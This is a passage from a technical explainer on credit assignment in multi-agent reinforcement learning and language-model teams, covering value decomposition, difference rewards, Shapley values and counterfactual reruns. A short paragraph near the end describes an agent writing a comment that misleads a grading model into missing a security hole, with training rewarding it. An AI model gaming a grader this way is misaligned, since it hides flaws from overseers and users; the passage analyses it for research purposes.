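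### Splitting the team's value

Value decomposition is an alternative to counterfactual rewards. The training program learns a formula that calculates the team's expected score from one number per agent, and each agent chooses the action that makes its own number highest. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017), the paper that described lazy agents, assumes that the team's expected score is the sum of these numbers. When its method, VDN, mispredicts the team's score, backpropagation can carry the error through the sum into each agent's network because the learned formula has derivatives, even though the world supplies none.

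A sum of the agents' individual values can't represent teamwork that is worth more than its parts. If two agents each choose A or B, and the team scores 0 when both choose A, 1 when only one chooses B and 8 when both choose B, the closest sum values the best outcome at only 6.5. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let one agent choose beforehand between this game and another that always scored 7. VDN, which uses such a sum, underestimated the better game and chose the one that scored 7.

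Their own method, QMIX, reached 8. It assumes only that raising one agent's number never lowers the prediction for the team. A mixing network combines the agents' numbers using weights that can change with the situation but can't be negative. If each agent then picks the action with its own highest number, those actions together have the highest predicted team score. Rashid and colleagues compare the mixing network to a manager who coordinates learning and can be dismissed after training. QMIX did better than both VDN and COMA on a set of StarCraft II battles.

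QMIX's assumption fails when an agent's best action depends on what the others are doing at the same moment. Suppose two agents each have one risky action and three safe ones. The team scores 8 if both take the risk, −12 if only one does and 0 if neither does. QMIX fits the permitted formula with the smallest squared error over all 16 combinations. Ranking the risky action first for both agents gives a total error of at least 518, while ranking it last gives 343. The agents therefore learn to play safe and score 0.

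*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) traces this kind of failure to the equal weight that QMIX gives every combination of actions. That diagnosis is right for larger games such as the one above, but not for the paper's own example, which has only two safe actions per agent. There the correct ranking has the smaller error, 288 against 320. The paper also proves that giving enough extra weight to the best combination always leads to the right choice, at least in an idealized setting. To find that combination, the training program needs a second estimate of the team's score without QMIX's restriction.

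### Credit and proxies

Giving each agent a separate reward creates a conflict of interest only if an agent can raise its reward by doing something that lowers the team's score. Difference rewards rule this out for any change by a single agent, so they preserve the team's goal. Personal enjoyment in the bar, the test results for one module and Moonshot's reward for creating sub-agents are proxies, which replace the team's goal with another.

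A proxy can still be useful. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) compared several rewards on simulated wildfires. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fought each fire, and each chose among 20 combinations of movement and suppression at every step. The proxy rewarded an agent for every map cell it treated on or next to the fire. The difference reward came from replaying each step without that agent's treatment.

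The agents learned with MAPPO, a common method that subtracts an ordinary baseline from the reward. The score is the average time that cells on the map burned, capped for each cell, so lower is better. The last column shows the results when ground crews had to carry their own water and could start firebreaks from burned ground.

| Reward | Standard rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
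| Proxy for work near the fire | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% | 11.3% |

The proxy was not factored, because it rewarded two crews for treating the same cell and rewarded treatments that saved nothing. It still beat the team reward in all eight pairs of training runs under the standard rules, presumably because the agents could learn from it more easily. A slightly wrong reward can be better than a correct one if it is much less noisy. The harm a wrong reward does depends on how far agents can raise their own rewards without helping the team, and in the bar example they could do so until the whole evening was ruined.

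The wildfire experiment's difference reward was itself partly a proxy, because each comparison covered only one step. For example, an agent might unlock a warehouse in step 1, which lets the team collect 10 points in step 2 whatever that agent does next. Removing the agent's action in either step doesn't change that step's reward, so the agent gets no credit, although the team would have scored nothing without it.

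*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) argues that adding up one-step difference rewards leaves the average gradient unchanged, but its proof wrongly assumes that an agent's current action doesn't affect later situations. Wolpert and colleagues avoided this mistake by removing everything that an agent's choice affects, including later events. COMA also avoids it, because its critic estimates the whole future score.

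In the wildfire simulation, a firebreak might save most of the land it protects several steps after a crew digs it, and the one-step reward doesn't count that land. In one fire that Moghaddasi examined closely, the trained crews favored putting water directly on the flames. Comparing outcomes over several steps would give firebreaks more credit.

Developers can also add hints to a reward without changing the goal by using potential-based shaping, which rewards an agent for reaching a promising situation and removes that reward when the agent leaves it. A soccer agent might gain a point when the ball enters the opponents' half and lose a point when it comes out, so it can't build up a score by passing the ball back and forth across the line. These hints provably don't change a game's Nash equilibria, which are the outcomes that no agent can improve for itself by changing only its own behavior.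 Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combined such hints with difference rewards.

When the team's score is a sum of separate rewards, developers can use those rewards directly. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) presents a method that trains agents toward the team's total while tracking which agents affect one another. The method must infer those links from what each agent observes, which is often hard to do accurately.

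### When two agents have to change together

Factoredness applies only to changes by one agent at a time. If four people are in the bar, any one of the 16 people at home would add 0.042 to the total by coming. If all 16 come at once, the total drops from 1.797 to 0.366. Agents that change their behavior gradually can usually correct such mistakes, but they can't always find an improvement that requires two of them to change at the same time.

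*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game, a small example that researchers still use as a test. Two agents choose an action at the same time, and both receive the score in the table. The payoffs are from *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), with the actions renamed.

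| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| First agent plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Both agents should play A. But when they start by choosing at random, the first agent averages −6.3 with A, −7.7 with B and 3.7 with C. C also has the highest average for the second agent, so both drift toward C and score 5. The second agent can then raise the score to 6 by switching to B, and the first can raise it to 7 by switching to B as well.

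The agents stop at a score of 7 because if either tries A alone, the score falls by 37. That agent's difference reward also falls by 37, whatever the default action is, because changing its action changes the reward and the team's score by the same amount. COMA's baseline doesn't help either, since it doesn't change the average gradient. When the partner plays only A or B, an agent does better with A than with B only if the partner plays A more than 47% of the time.

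Experiments confirm that better information for the critic isn't enough. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents settled on C whether the critic saw only one agent's information or everyone's. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), three standard methods scored 150 or 175 over repeated plays of the game, while an optimistic method scored 275, the highest possible score.

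Optimistic learners discount bad results that may have come from a partner's experiments. An agent that remembers that A can score 11, and gives less weight to the −30, will keep trying A until its partner plays it too. This is safe in the climbing game because the same pair of actions always gets the same score. When scores depend partly on chance, an optimistic agent can mistake a bad gamble for a good plan because it once scored well.

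Letting one agent act first also solves the problem. If the second agent sees the first one's choice and replies as well as it can, the team scores 11 after A, 7 after B and 6 after C, so the first agent learns to play A. *AgentMixer* (2024) found that a method of this kind reached the best pair, while most of the other methods tested did not. The paper's own method, which coordinates the agents' choices during training and then teaches them to act separately, also succeeded.

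Difference rewards also give little guidance when a task requires several agents to act together. If three robots have to push a box together, one robot pushing alone moves nothing and gets a difference reward of zero, the same as it would get for standing still. Moghaddasi describes a method called D++ that calculates the reward as if there were extra copies of the robot. Three copies would move the box, so the robot gets credit for pushing even when no others are helping.

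### When the estimate is wrong

COMA's guarantee assumes that the critic is accurate. Errors in the baseline alone do no harm on average, because the baseline's average contribution is zero whatever its value. But COMA also uses the critic to estimate the value of the action the agent took, and an error in that estimate can send training in the wrong direction.

In the two-agent example, suppose that the second agent is useless and the critic wrongly values the first agent's useless action at 2 instead of 0. It correctly values the helpful action at 1, so its baseline is 1.5. If the training program subtracts this baseline from the real score, the changes are −¼ after a helpful action and +¾ after a useless one, which average to the correct +¼. If it also replaces the real score with the critic's value, both changes are −¼, and the agent learns to choose the action the critic overvalues,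 which lowers the team's score.

For a single step, Castellini and colleagues keep the real reward in the first term and use a learned estimate only in the baseline. They also point out that immediate rewards are easier to learn than total future scores, because the correct future score changes as the agents and the critic change.

The wildfire experiment also tested COMA-style critics that had extra information about the agents' positions and equipment. Agents trained with credit from these critics scored 27.0%, slightly worse than the 26.6% for the ordinary team reward. Half of these agents had stopped learning because their outputs were stuck beyond a fixed limit. Removing the limit solved this problem but didn't improve the score.

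Moghaddasi examined four critics that did very well by the usual standard, explaining 91% to 95% of the variation in the team's results. But when he replayed the same moments with each of an agent's 20 actions, he found that the critics' credit for individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large, depending on the moments and the number of replays.

A critic can predict results well and still assign credit badly, because most of the variation in results has nothing to do with any one agent's choice. For example, where a fire starts might change the final damage by 40 points, while a crew's next move changes it by 0.1. A critic whose predictions are off by 2 points would look accurate, but its error would be 20 times the size of the effect it is meant to measure. The training data also contain a result only for the action the agent took, so the critic's estimates for the other 19 possible actions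 have to come from data on other moments.

Credit that is uniformly too large may not matter much, since MAPPO rescales it before each update. The critics' other errors are more worrying. They ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, which do very different jobs, and had done so even before training. They also gave credit in many cases where all 20 actions led to exactly the same result in every replay. Moghaddasi could not establish the correct ranking, because even 256 replays of each action left too much noise.

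Recent work therefore tries to run counterfactuals instead of predicting them. The two runs being compared should have the same random events as well as the same starting point. In the wildfire simulator, one-step credits were 934 times as variable when the second run used fresh random events as when it reused those from the first. The treatments can't make a fire worse, yet nearly half the credits were negative with fresh events. None were negative when the events were reused.

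The comparison also takes more computation than asking a critic, because each agent needs at least one extra replay. Many developers still choose a plain team reward, which avoids both the extra computation and the critic's errors in assigning credit. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) rerun the work of a team of language models from a recorded message. A rerun is exact only if the record includes everything that affects what happens next. This is possible for a conversation between agents, but not for a customer who has already read their reply.

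## How credit is assigned in teams of language models

Developers usually train teams of language models on a team reward. Most of the multi-agent papers that Zhang surveyed in May 2026 train with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which runs the team several times on the same task and subtracts the average score from each run's score. If five of eight runs succeed, the average is 0.625, so every message in a successful run gets a credit of 0.375 and every message in a failed run gets −0.625. A blank response in a successful run therefore gets as much credit as a useful calculation, as in ReMA.

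COMA and difference rewards can tell agents' contributions apart, but neither carries over directly to language models.

### Long messages, changing teams and costly reruns

COMA's baseline averages over every action an agent could have taken. That is easy when an agent has 20 possible moves, but a language model's action is usually a whole message. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible messages of 100 tokens. A training program can sample a few alternatives but can't list them all. And because agents seldom write the same message twice, a critic has little training data on any one message.

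The number of agents can also change during a run. QMIX combines one number from each member of a fixed team, whereas the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5 learned how many sub-agents to create, up to 100. Judging a decision to create a sub-agent requires knowing what would have happened from the same point without it. Zhang points out that ordinary runs contain that information only if the orchestrator sometimes creates a sub-agent and sometimes doesn't in comparable situations. Moonshot avoided part of the credit assignment problem by freezing Kimi's sub-agents and training only the orchestrator.

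The third obstacle is the amount of computation required. Rerunning a 131,000-token attempt once for each of ten agents would take another 1.3 million tokens. Some methods need a result for every possible subset of the team, which means 1,024 subsets for ten agents and more than a million for twenty.

### Removing an agent

Leaving one agent out is among the cheapest counterfactuals. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of models on math problems. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The pair makes four attempts at each problem, and the Solver makes four more without seeing any reasoning. The method, CCPO, bases the Thinker's credit on

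pair's score − Solver's score alone

The Thinker gets 1 if the pair is right and the lone Solver is wrong, −1 if the pair is wrong and the lone Solver is right, and 0 otherwise.

This is a difference reward with silence as the default action, so subtracting the lone score doesn't change the Thinker's average update. Li and colleagues prove that the subtraction also reduces noise if the lone score is a better baseline than zero.

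But GRPO already uses a baseline, the average score over attempts at the same problem, and subtracting the score of a separate solo attempt as well adds noise. Suppose the pair solves a problem 70% of the time and the lone Solver 40%. The pair's score has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while the difference between the two scores has a variance of 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. Apart from some rescaling, CCPO therefore gives the Thinker the same average update direction as the team reward, with about twice the variance.

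CCPO can't treat the Solver the same way, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to score. It rewards the Solver with a mixture of the pair's score and the Solver's score when working alone. The pair's score gets half the weight if the Thinker has made no difference on average, and more if the Thinker has been helpful. The mixture is meant to keep the Solver competent when the Thinker's reasoning is poor.

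The table compares CCPO with a shared team reward, both trained with GRPO. It shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 and on AMC23, a much smaller set of competition problems.

| Model | MATH500, team reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, team reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
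| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

Across five benchmarks, CCPO did better than the team reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. With GSPO, another learning method, it did better in four comparisons, worse in three and equally well in three. One of the worse results was on MATH500, where a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scored 84.4% with CCPO and 87.0% with the team reward. These results are weak evidence that removal credit helps, because each figure comes from a single training run, CCPO used extra computation for the solo attempts, and one point on MATH500 is five problems.

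The trained Solvers used what the Thinkers wrote. Removing the Thinker at test time lowered MATH500 scores by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three pairs tested.

Li and colleagues also tried SEPO, a method closer to an office performance review, in which each agent rates its own contribution and its partner's. The ratings slightly adjust a reward of +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. An agent whose share of the ratings is above its average gets more credit after a success and more blame after a failure, which discourages agents from overrating their own contributions. For example, an agent with a share of 0.6 and an average of 0.5 gets a reward of 1.02 or −1.02. SEPO matched the team reward on MATH500 with the Olmo model. When the researchers paired Olmo with a smaller Qwen model, SEPO gained 10 points on AMC23 but lost 2.6 on another math benchmark.

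### Removal credit for a planner and its workers

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method that applies removal credit to larger teams. A planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers use search and other tools to complete them. The planner and workers share one model's weights but have different instructions. Each agent's reward combines the team's score, credit for its own contribution and a score for making valid tool calls.

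SHARP calculates a worker's credit by masking that worker in the recorded run and checking whether the final answer is still correct. It leaves the other agents and their interactions in place. This takes less computation than calculating a Shapley value, which the "S" in SHARP refers to, but it can undervalue a worker if a later message repeats what that worker found.

The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. This can reward fragile plans. Suppose a planner has two workers, each of which succeeds 80% of the time. If it splits the task into two essential pieces, the team succeeds 64% of the time, and both workers are indispensable whenever it does, so their average credit is 0.64. If the planner instead gives both workers the whole task and accepts either correct result, the team succeeds 96% of the time. But a worker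 is then indispensable only when it succeeds and the other fails, so the average credit is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

The planner's reward also includes the team's score, which counts against the fragile plan. In this example, the planner would still prefer the fragile plan if its contribution credit had more than two-thirds the weight of the team's score.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, SHARP averaged 32.6% on four sets of questions that require search and tool use. A single agent trained with GRPO averaged 27.9%, and the best rival team, which used one broadcast reward, averaged 30.8%. SHARP's lead over that team was 1.75 points. The 14.05% improvement over multi-agent methods that the paper highlights is a relative figure averaged over several rivals. Among the four sets, the lead over the best rival was 3.8 points on MuSiQue, where questions require several linked facts, but only 0.2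 on FRAMES. With a Llama model, SHARP did worse on FRAMES than a rival that used a broadcast reward. Training reduced the share of harmful sub-agents from 5.48% to 4.40%.

### What Shapley values reward

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time, and record how much the score rises when each one joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of joining. For a team N of n agents, where v(S) is the score of a subset S, it is

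φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out agent i.

Suppose a solver alone succeeds 40% of the time, a planner alone never succeeds, and the two together succeed 70% of the time. If the solver joins first, it adds 40 percentage points and the planner then adds 30. If the planner joins first, it adds nothing and the solver then adds 70. The solver's Shapley credit is the average of its two contributions, (40 + 70) ÷ 2 = 55, and the planner's is (30 + 0) ÷ 2 = 15. These credits add up to 70, the team's score. Removal credit, the drop in the team's score when an agent is removed, is 70 for the solver and 30 for the planner, which add up to 100.

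In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose training language-model teams on Shapley values because these values divide the team's score fairly. Agents with equal effects on the score get equal credit, an agent with no effect gets none, and the credits add up to the score. The researchers also argue that Shapley values prevent competition, because an agent that sabotages others reduces the total to be divided and so can't increase its own share.

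That argument fails if an agent harms the team while improving its own solo performance. Suppose the solver learns to ignore the plan and work everything out itself. It now succeeds 60% of the time, with or without the planner.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 40 | 60 |
| Planner and solver | 70 | 60 |
| Solver's removal credit | 70 | 60 |
| Planner's removal credit | 30 | 0 |
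| Solver's Shapley credit | 55 | 60 |
| Planner's Shapley credit | 15 | 0 |

The solver's Shapley credit rises even though the team does worse. Because the planner scores nothing alone, the solver's Shapley credit is half its solo score plus half the team's score. It rises whenever the solver's solo score rises by more than the team's score falls. The solver's removal credit falls by 10 points, as much as the team's score, because the planner's solo score hasn't changed.

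Removal credit is factored, but the Shapley value generally isn't, because its shares must add up to the team's score. The same requirement causes the problem for Holmström's workers. Shapley values are still a reasonable way to describe who contributed to a result. In this example, the planner's Shapley credit even points in the right direction, though it is half the size of its removal credit.

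Training can avoid the conflict by updating the solver only on the messages it wrote in the full team's runs. If the program samples the solo results separately from those runs, they act as a baseline and don't change the average update. That update then points in the same direction as one from a plain team reward but is half as large, and the plain reward needs no solo runs.

CCPO's mixed reward for the Solver has a similar weakness if training applies it to both solo and team answers. If the Solver succeeds 40% of the time alone and 70% of the time with its partner, and the results are independent, the formula puts about 61% of the weight on the team's standardized score and 39% on the solo score. If those weights stayed fixed, the change in the table would make the team worse but raise the Solver's reward slightly, adding 0.16 through the solo score and subtracting 0.13 through the team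 score.

Yang and colleagues propose replaying each recorded run up to the first message from an excluded agent, then letting the remaining agents continue. In failed runs, they would look for the first error and reward later attempts to repair it. This is a sensible change to a common method for single models, which marks everything after the first error as wrong. In a team, that method would penalize an agent for fixing a colleague's mistake. The paper reports no experiments.

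### Comparing each agent with its own record

Even with the right rewards, training can become unstable if agents share one baseline. Dr. MAS, a 2026 method by Feng and colleagues, normalizes rewards separately for each agent. According to Zhang, the paper's central finding is that ordinary GRPO is unstable in teams without this step. Chen and colleagues report that Feng's team attributes the instability to agents sharing a baseline when their rewards are distributed differently.

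Agents can have different reward distributions even under a team reward if they take part in different runs. Suppose a team succeeds 70% of the time overall and calls a repair agent only when the first attempt has failed. Those runs are harder, and only 30% succeed. With a shared baseline of 0.7, the repair agent gets 0.3 after a success and −0.7 after a failure, which averages −0.4. With its own baseline of 0.3, it gets 0.7 after a success and −0.3 after a failure, which averages zero.

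The shared baseline doesn't change the average gradient, but it makes the updates noisier. The average squared credit is 0.37 with the shared baseline and 0.21 with the agent's own. In a small batch, the shared baseline can also lower the probability of almost everything the repair agent wrote, good or bad.

Dividing by each agent's standard deviation also keeps an agent with widely varying rewards from dominating the updates. A sales manager does something similar by comparing people within a territory instead of nationwide. Normalization doesn't identify which message helped, though, so SHARP and CCPO combine it with their removal credits.

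### Changing one message and running the team again

An agent can be essential to a team and still write a poor message. Chen and colleagues therefore assign credit to individual messages with a method called C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation). It works in four steps:

1. Run the team and record everything it writes.
2. Return to the point before one message and sample several alternatives from the same agent.
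3. Insert each alternative and let the later agents finish the task, several times if necessary.
4. Compare each alternative's average score with the average for the others.

Suppose a planner writes four plans, and a solver tries each plan four times. The plans succeed four times, twice, once and once. The first plan's success rate is 1 and the other three average one-third, so its credit is the difference, 0.67. The second plan gets 0, and the last two get −0.33 each. You could not work out these differences from the team reward for any single run.

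The alternatives share everything that happened before the message, but later agents may respond to each one differently. C3 counts those responses as part of the message's effect.

Removing a message compares it with silence instead of with other messages the agent might have written. Chen and colleagues prove that this shifts the credits of all alternatives at one point by the same amount. The shift doesn't change which plan ranks best, but it can distort comparisons between agents, and more reruns don't remove it. They measured it on 150 math problems by deleting the first message in a three-agent team. At the 52 points where that message mattered most, the shifts averaged close to zero, but their average absolute size was 0.20, partly because of sampling noise.

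### When the record is the whole state

*The Trace Is the State* is named after its condition for an exact rerun. The trace, or written record, must contain the whole state, which is everything that affects what happens next. Later messages and scores then have the same probabilities after restarting from the trace as they would after returning to the original moment.

"Exact" here means that C3 has no systematic error. It still has sampling noise, since each alternative gets only a few reruns. If n alternatives share B reruns equally, the variance of one credit is

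σ² × n² ÷ [B × (n − 1)]

where σ² is the variance of the score after a given message. With σ² = 0.25, four alternatives and 16 reruns, the variance is 0.083, which is a standard error of about 0.29. Four times as many reruns would halve the standard error. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, and in tests with up to ten agents the observed noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the prediction.

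Larger teams are still harder to train this way, because one message may have little effect on the final result. The researchers measured reliability by splitting the reruns in half and checking whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none. These are the results for the first message in each team, with four alternatives and four reruns of each. "Signal" is the variance of the alternatives' true values, and "noise" is the sampling variance of a four-run average.

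| Team | Signal | Noise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Four agents, two working in parallel | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Three agents in a chain | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Five agents in a chain | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten agents in a chain | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so its alternatives differ little. By the formula that Chen and colleagues use, ranking them as reliably as in the two-agent team would take more than 200 reruns per alternative instead of four, and each rerun would involve the other nine agents.

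Critics did much worse than reruns in the two-agent team. The researchers trained a critic on the results from 400 decision points and tested it on 100 others, using 16 fresh reruns per alternative as the reference. Where the rankings could be compared, the critic's rank correlation with the reference was 0.29. C3 reached 0.69 with four reruns per alternative, while the correlation between two separate sets of 16 reruns was only 0.73. Giving the critic up to four times as much training data didn't close the gap.

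Reusing the same random draws can make reruns more informative, as it did in the wildfire simulation. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a single agent that answers questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The program picks each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest. It labels the random numbers by turn, line and position, so the rerun can reuse them after a decision is changed. The share of cases in which credit had the wrong sign fell from 21.7% to 6.9%.

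With a 3-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 42.7% on seven benchmarks and generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO. GRPO averaged 37.4%, or 38.1% with twice its usual tokens, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. A team of models could use this method if its tools gave repeatable results.

### When a rerun is not exact

In the workflows that Chen and colleagues tested, every agent's input came from the task, fixed instructions and earlier messages, all of which were in the trace. Other systems need a record that also includes what each tool received and returned, the tool's version, any changes the tool made, the agents' stored memories, and the decisions about which agent acts next. If an agent keeps private notes outside the trace, a rerun may restore the conversation but not the notes.

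Random events don't have to be recorded if the program can redraw them with the right probabilities. A dice roll after the changed message can come out differently, which adds noise to the credit but doesn't bias it. But if an agent has bought the last seat on a flight, restoring the text doesn't put the seat back on sale. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee in such cases, and they advise developers to assume that a system has hidden state unless they can show otherwise.

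Hidden state can even make it impossible to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang gives a proof that applies to the following case. A database is locked half the time. An agent can see whether it is locked, but the log doesn't record this. The agent retries its request only when the database is locked, and it always succeeds. Retrying might be essential when the database is locked and harmless when it is open, so its average effect would be +½. Or retrying might be unnecessary when the database is locked and corrupt the data when it is open, so its average effect would be −½. Both possibilities would produce the same log, so collecting more logs can't show which is true.

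A smaller problem is that feeding the old text back into the model doesn't always reproduce its internal calculations exactly, because the result can vary slightly with how the computer groups requests. Zhang recommends measuring this variation by repeating reruns that should be identical before interpreting small credits.

Exact reruns also take the other agents' current behavior as given, so they don't solve the climbing game, where two agents have to change together.

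### Training with exact credit

Chen and colleagues trained two-agent math teams with C3, with MAPPO and with a multi-agent form of GRPO that gives every message in a run the same score. All the teams started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training was run separately with limits of 512 and 2,048 tokens per message. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

| Method | MATH500, short limit | MATH500, long limit | Four benchmarks, long limit | Training tokens, long limit |
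|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained team | not reported | 88.5 | 63.0 | none |
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 | 64.2 | 192 million |
| Multi-agent GRPO | 74.5 | 89.0 | 64.0 | 214 million |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 | 65.3 | 120 million |

C3's 8.3-point lead over GRPO under the short limit persisted across five training runs. But under the longer limit, even the untrained team scored 88.5%, higher than any trained team under the short one. Much of C3's gain under the short limit may therefore have come from learning to finish within 512 tokens. Under the longer limit, C3 improved on the untrained team by one point on MATH500 and 2.3 points on average.

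The long-limit figures come from one trained model per method. GRPO's figures are from step 250, before its training broke down. Its final model scored 1.9% on MATH500.

C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, even though it executes every counterfactual. For each problem, it generates two plans and four solutions per plan, for a total of 10 messages. Eight complete runs, each with its own plan, would take 16. The saving comes from reusing plans and depends on having few decision points. If eight alternatives were divided equally among five agents, each would have fewer than two, and C3 needs at least two to make a comparison.

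### How much evidence there is

Zhang's May 2026 survey covers 84 works, including benchmarks and older research. It classifies 23 as assigning signals to whole agents and only 2 as assigning them to messages. C3 is the only one that explicitly calculates counterfactual credit for messages. The survey found no method that trains a team to decide when to stop.

Zhang's other survey covers papers up to the end of July 2026 and includes 56 methods whose main contribution is credit assignment for language models. Only four are for multi-agent systems. Zhang wrote both surveys and selected the papers by judgment, so the counts are rough guides to the field and not independent estimates. They also can't include work from the past few months.

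The experiments are narrow too. CCPO and C3 were trained on math with teams of two or three agents, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 can run up to 300 sub-agents. Li and colleagues compared CCPO with a team reward, and Chen and colleagues compared C3 with a team reward and a critic, but neither group trained a team with the other's method. The two groups also used different models, token limits and amounts of computation, so their gains can't be ranked against each other. Reruns clearly measure the effect of a message better than the critics tested so far, but there is much less evidence that training with them produces a much better team.

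### What an employer can learn about an employee

If a team's trace contains its whole state, a developer can return the agents to an earlier point, give them a different plan, and compare the outcomes over, for example, 16 runs. The reset agents remember nothing of the other runs, so they can't adapt to the experiment. An employer usually sees one plan and one result, and can't rerun a failed product launch to see whether a different plan would have worked better.

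Managers get something like a removal test when an employee takes leave. But colleagues prepare for the absence, postpone some work and learn to manage without that person. The customers and the season may also change. A month's absence therefore gives only a rough idea of what the employee contributes, and it doesn't show whether a particular memo was better than others they might have written.

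A developer can use more computation to rerun a task and get more of the information about performance on which Holmström's optimal contract depends. Enough reruns will reveal a sub-agent's careless work if it lowers the team's chance of success, even if nobody can tell from reading the work. In this respect, moral hazard is a much smaller problem for developers than for employers, as long as the task can be replayed and the score measures what matters.

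A flawed score causes the same problem as in Holmström and Milgrom's model of jobs with several tasks. Suppose another model grades a team's program, and one agent writes a comment that leads the grader to miss a security hole. Reruns will correctly show that the comment raises the score, so training will encourage more comments like it. More reruns would measure that effect more precisely but wouldn't fix the score.

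## Where the gradient stops: shared weights, frozen sub-agents and separate owners

Removal credits and reruns are useful only to someone who can retrain the agents. A developer can retrain every part of some collectives but only one part of others, and when the agents belong to several companies, nobody can retrain the whole. Agents that the training signal doesn't reach need some other guidance or incentive, such as an instruction or a payment.

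The table starts with the arrangement in which one training signal reaches furthest.

| Arrangement | What the parts share | Problem that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A single network | one loss, with a derivative for every weight | habits that agree during training but conflict later |
| Agents linked by differentiable messages | one score, and derivatives that pass through the messages | noisy credit for actions in the outside world |
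| One model in several roles | weights, and usually the score | a lazy role, or roles that conflict because developers score them separately |
| Separate policies with a team reward | the score | slow learning, and settling on a poor routine |
| A trained orchestrator over frozen sub-agents | the task, but only the orchestrator learns from the score | useless delegation or none, and sub-agents that never learn what the orchestrator needs |
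| Separately trained models joined by prompts | instructions and messages | wrong guesses about what another model will do |
| Agents with different owners | whatever the owners agree to exchange | hidden effort, free-riding and withheld information |

In the last five arrangements, agents can also lose information when they pass work on as text.

### Messages that carry derivatives

Backpropagation stops at a sampled word because a small change in a weight usually leaves the word the same. Suppose that in the earlier two-weight network, w1 = 2 feeds a switch that outputs 1 for any positive number and 0 otherwise. Raising w1 to 2.01 doesn't change the switch's output, so the gradient for w1 is zero even if the final answer is badly wrong.

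*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method called DIAL that avoids this problem. During training, agents send each other continuous numbers instead of symbols, so the receiver's error can pass back through the message into the sender's weights. The program adds random noise to each number, then squashes it into the range from 0 to 1. After training, the agents round every message to a single bit. Rounding does little harm because the noise makes values near the middle unreliable, so the agents learn to send values close to 0 or 1.

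One of the tests was a riddle about prisoners who enter a room one at a time, in random order, and can leave a light on or off for the next visitor. They all go free if one correctly announces that everyone has been in the room. With three agents, DIAL learned the best strategy faster than a version that treated messages as ordinary actions and learned them from the reward. With four agents that each had separate weights, the reward-only version did no better than agents that could not communicate.

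CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus introduced in the same year, goes further by giving each agent the average of the other agents' internal numbers at every layer, so the team is in effect one large network with the agents as modules. In one test, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 each had to pull a different one of five levers, and the score was the fraction of levers pulled. Agents trained with CommNet by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, compared with 0.59 for agents that couldn't communicate.

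In both methods, a sender learns exactly how a small change in its message would have affected the receiver's calculations. This removes most of the uncertainty about how to assign credit for communication. It doesn't help assign credit for the agents' subsequent actions in the world, because those still produce a score without a derivative.

Recent work on language models has revived the idea of sending internal numbers instead of words, but usually without training the sender. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to translate the numbers one model stores about a text into a form another model can use. Accuracy was about 3% to 5% higher than with text messages, and the pair answered about twice as fast. Both models stayed frozen and the loss adjusted only the translator, so the sender was never trained to produce output suited to the receiver. LatentMAS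 (Zou and colleagues, 2025) passes internal states between agents without any training.

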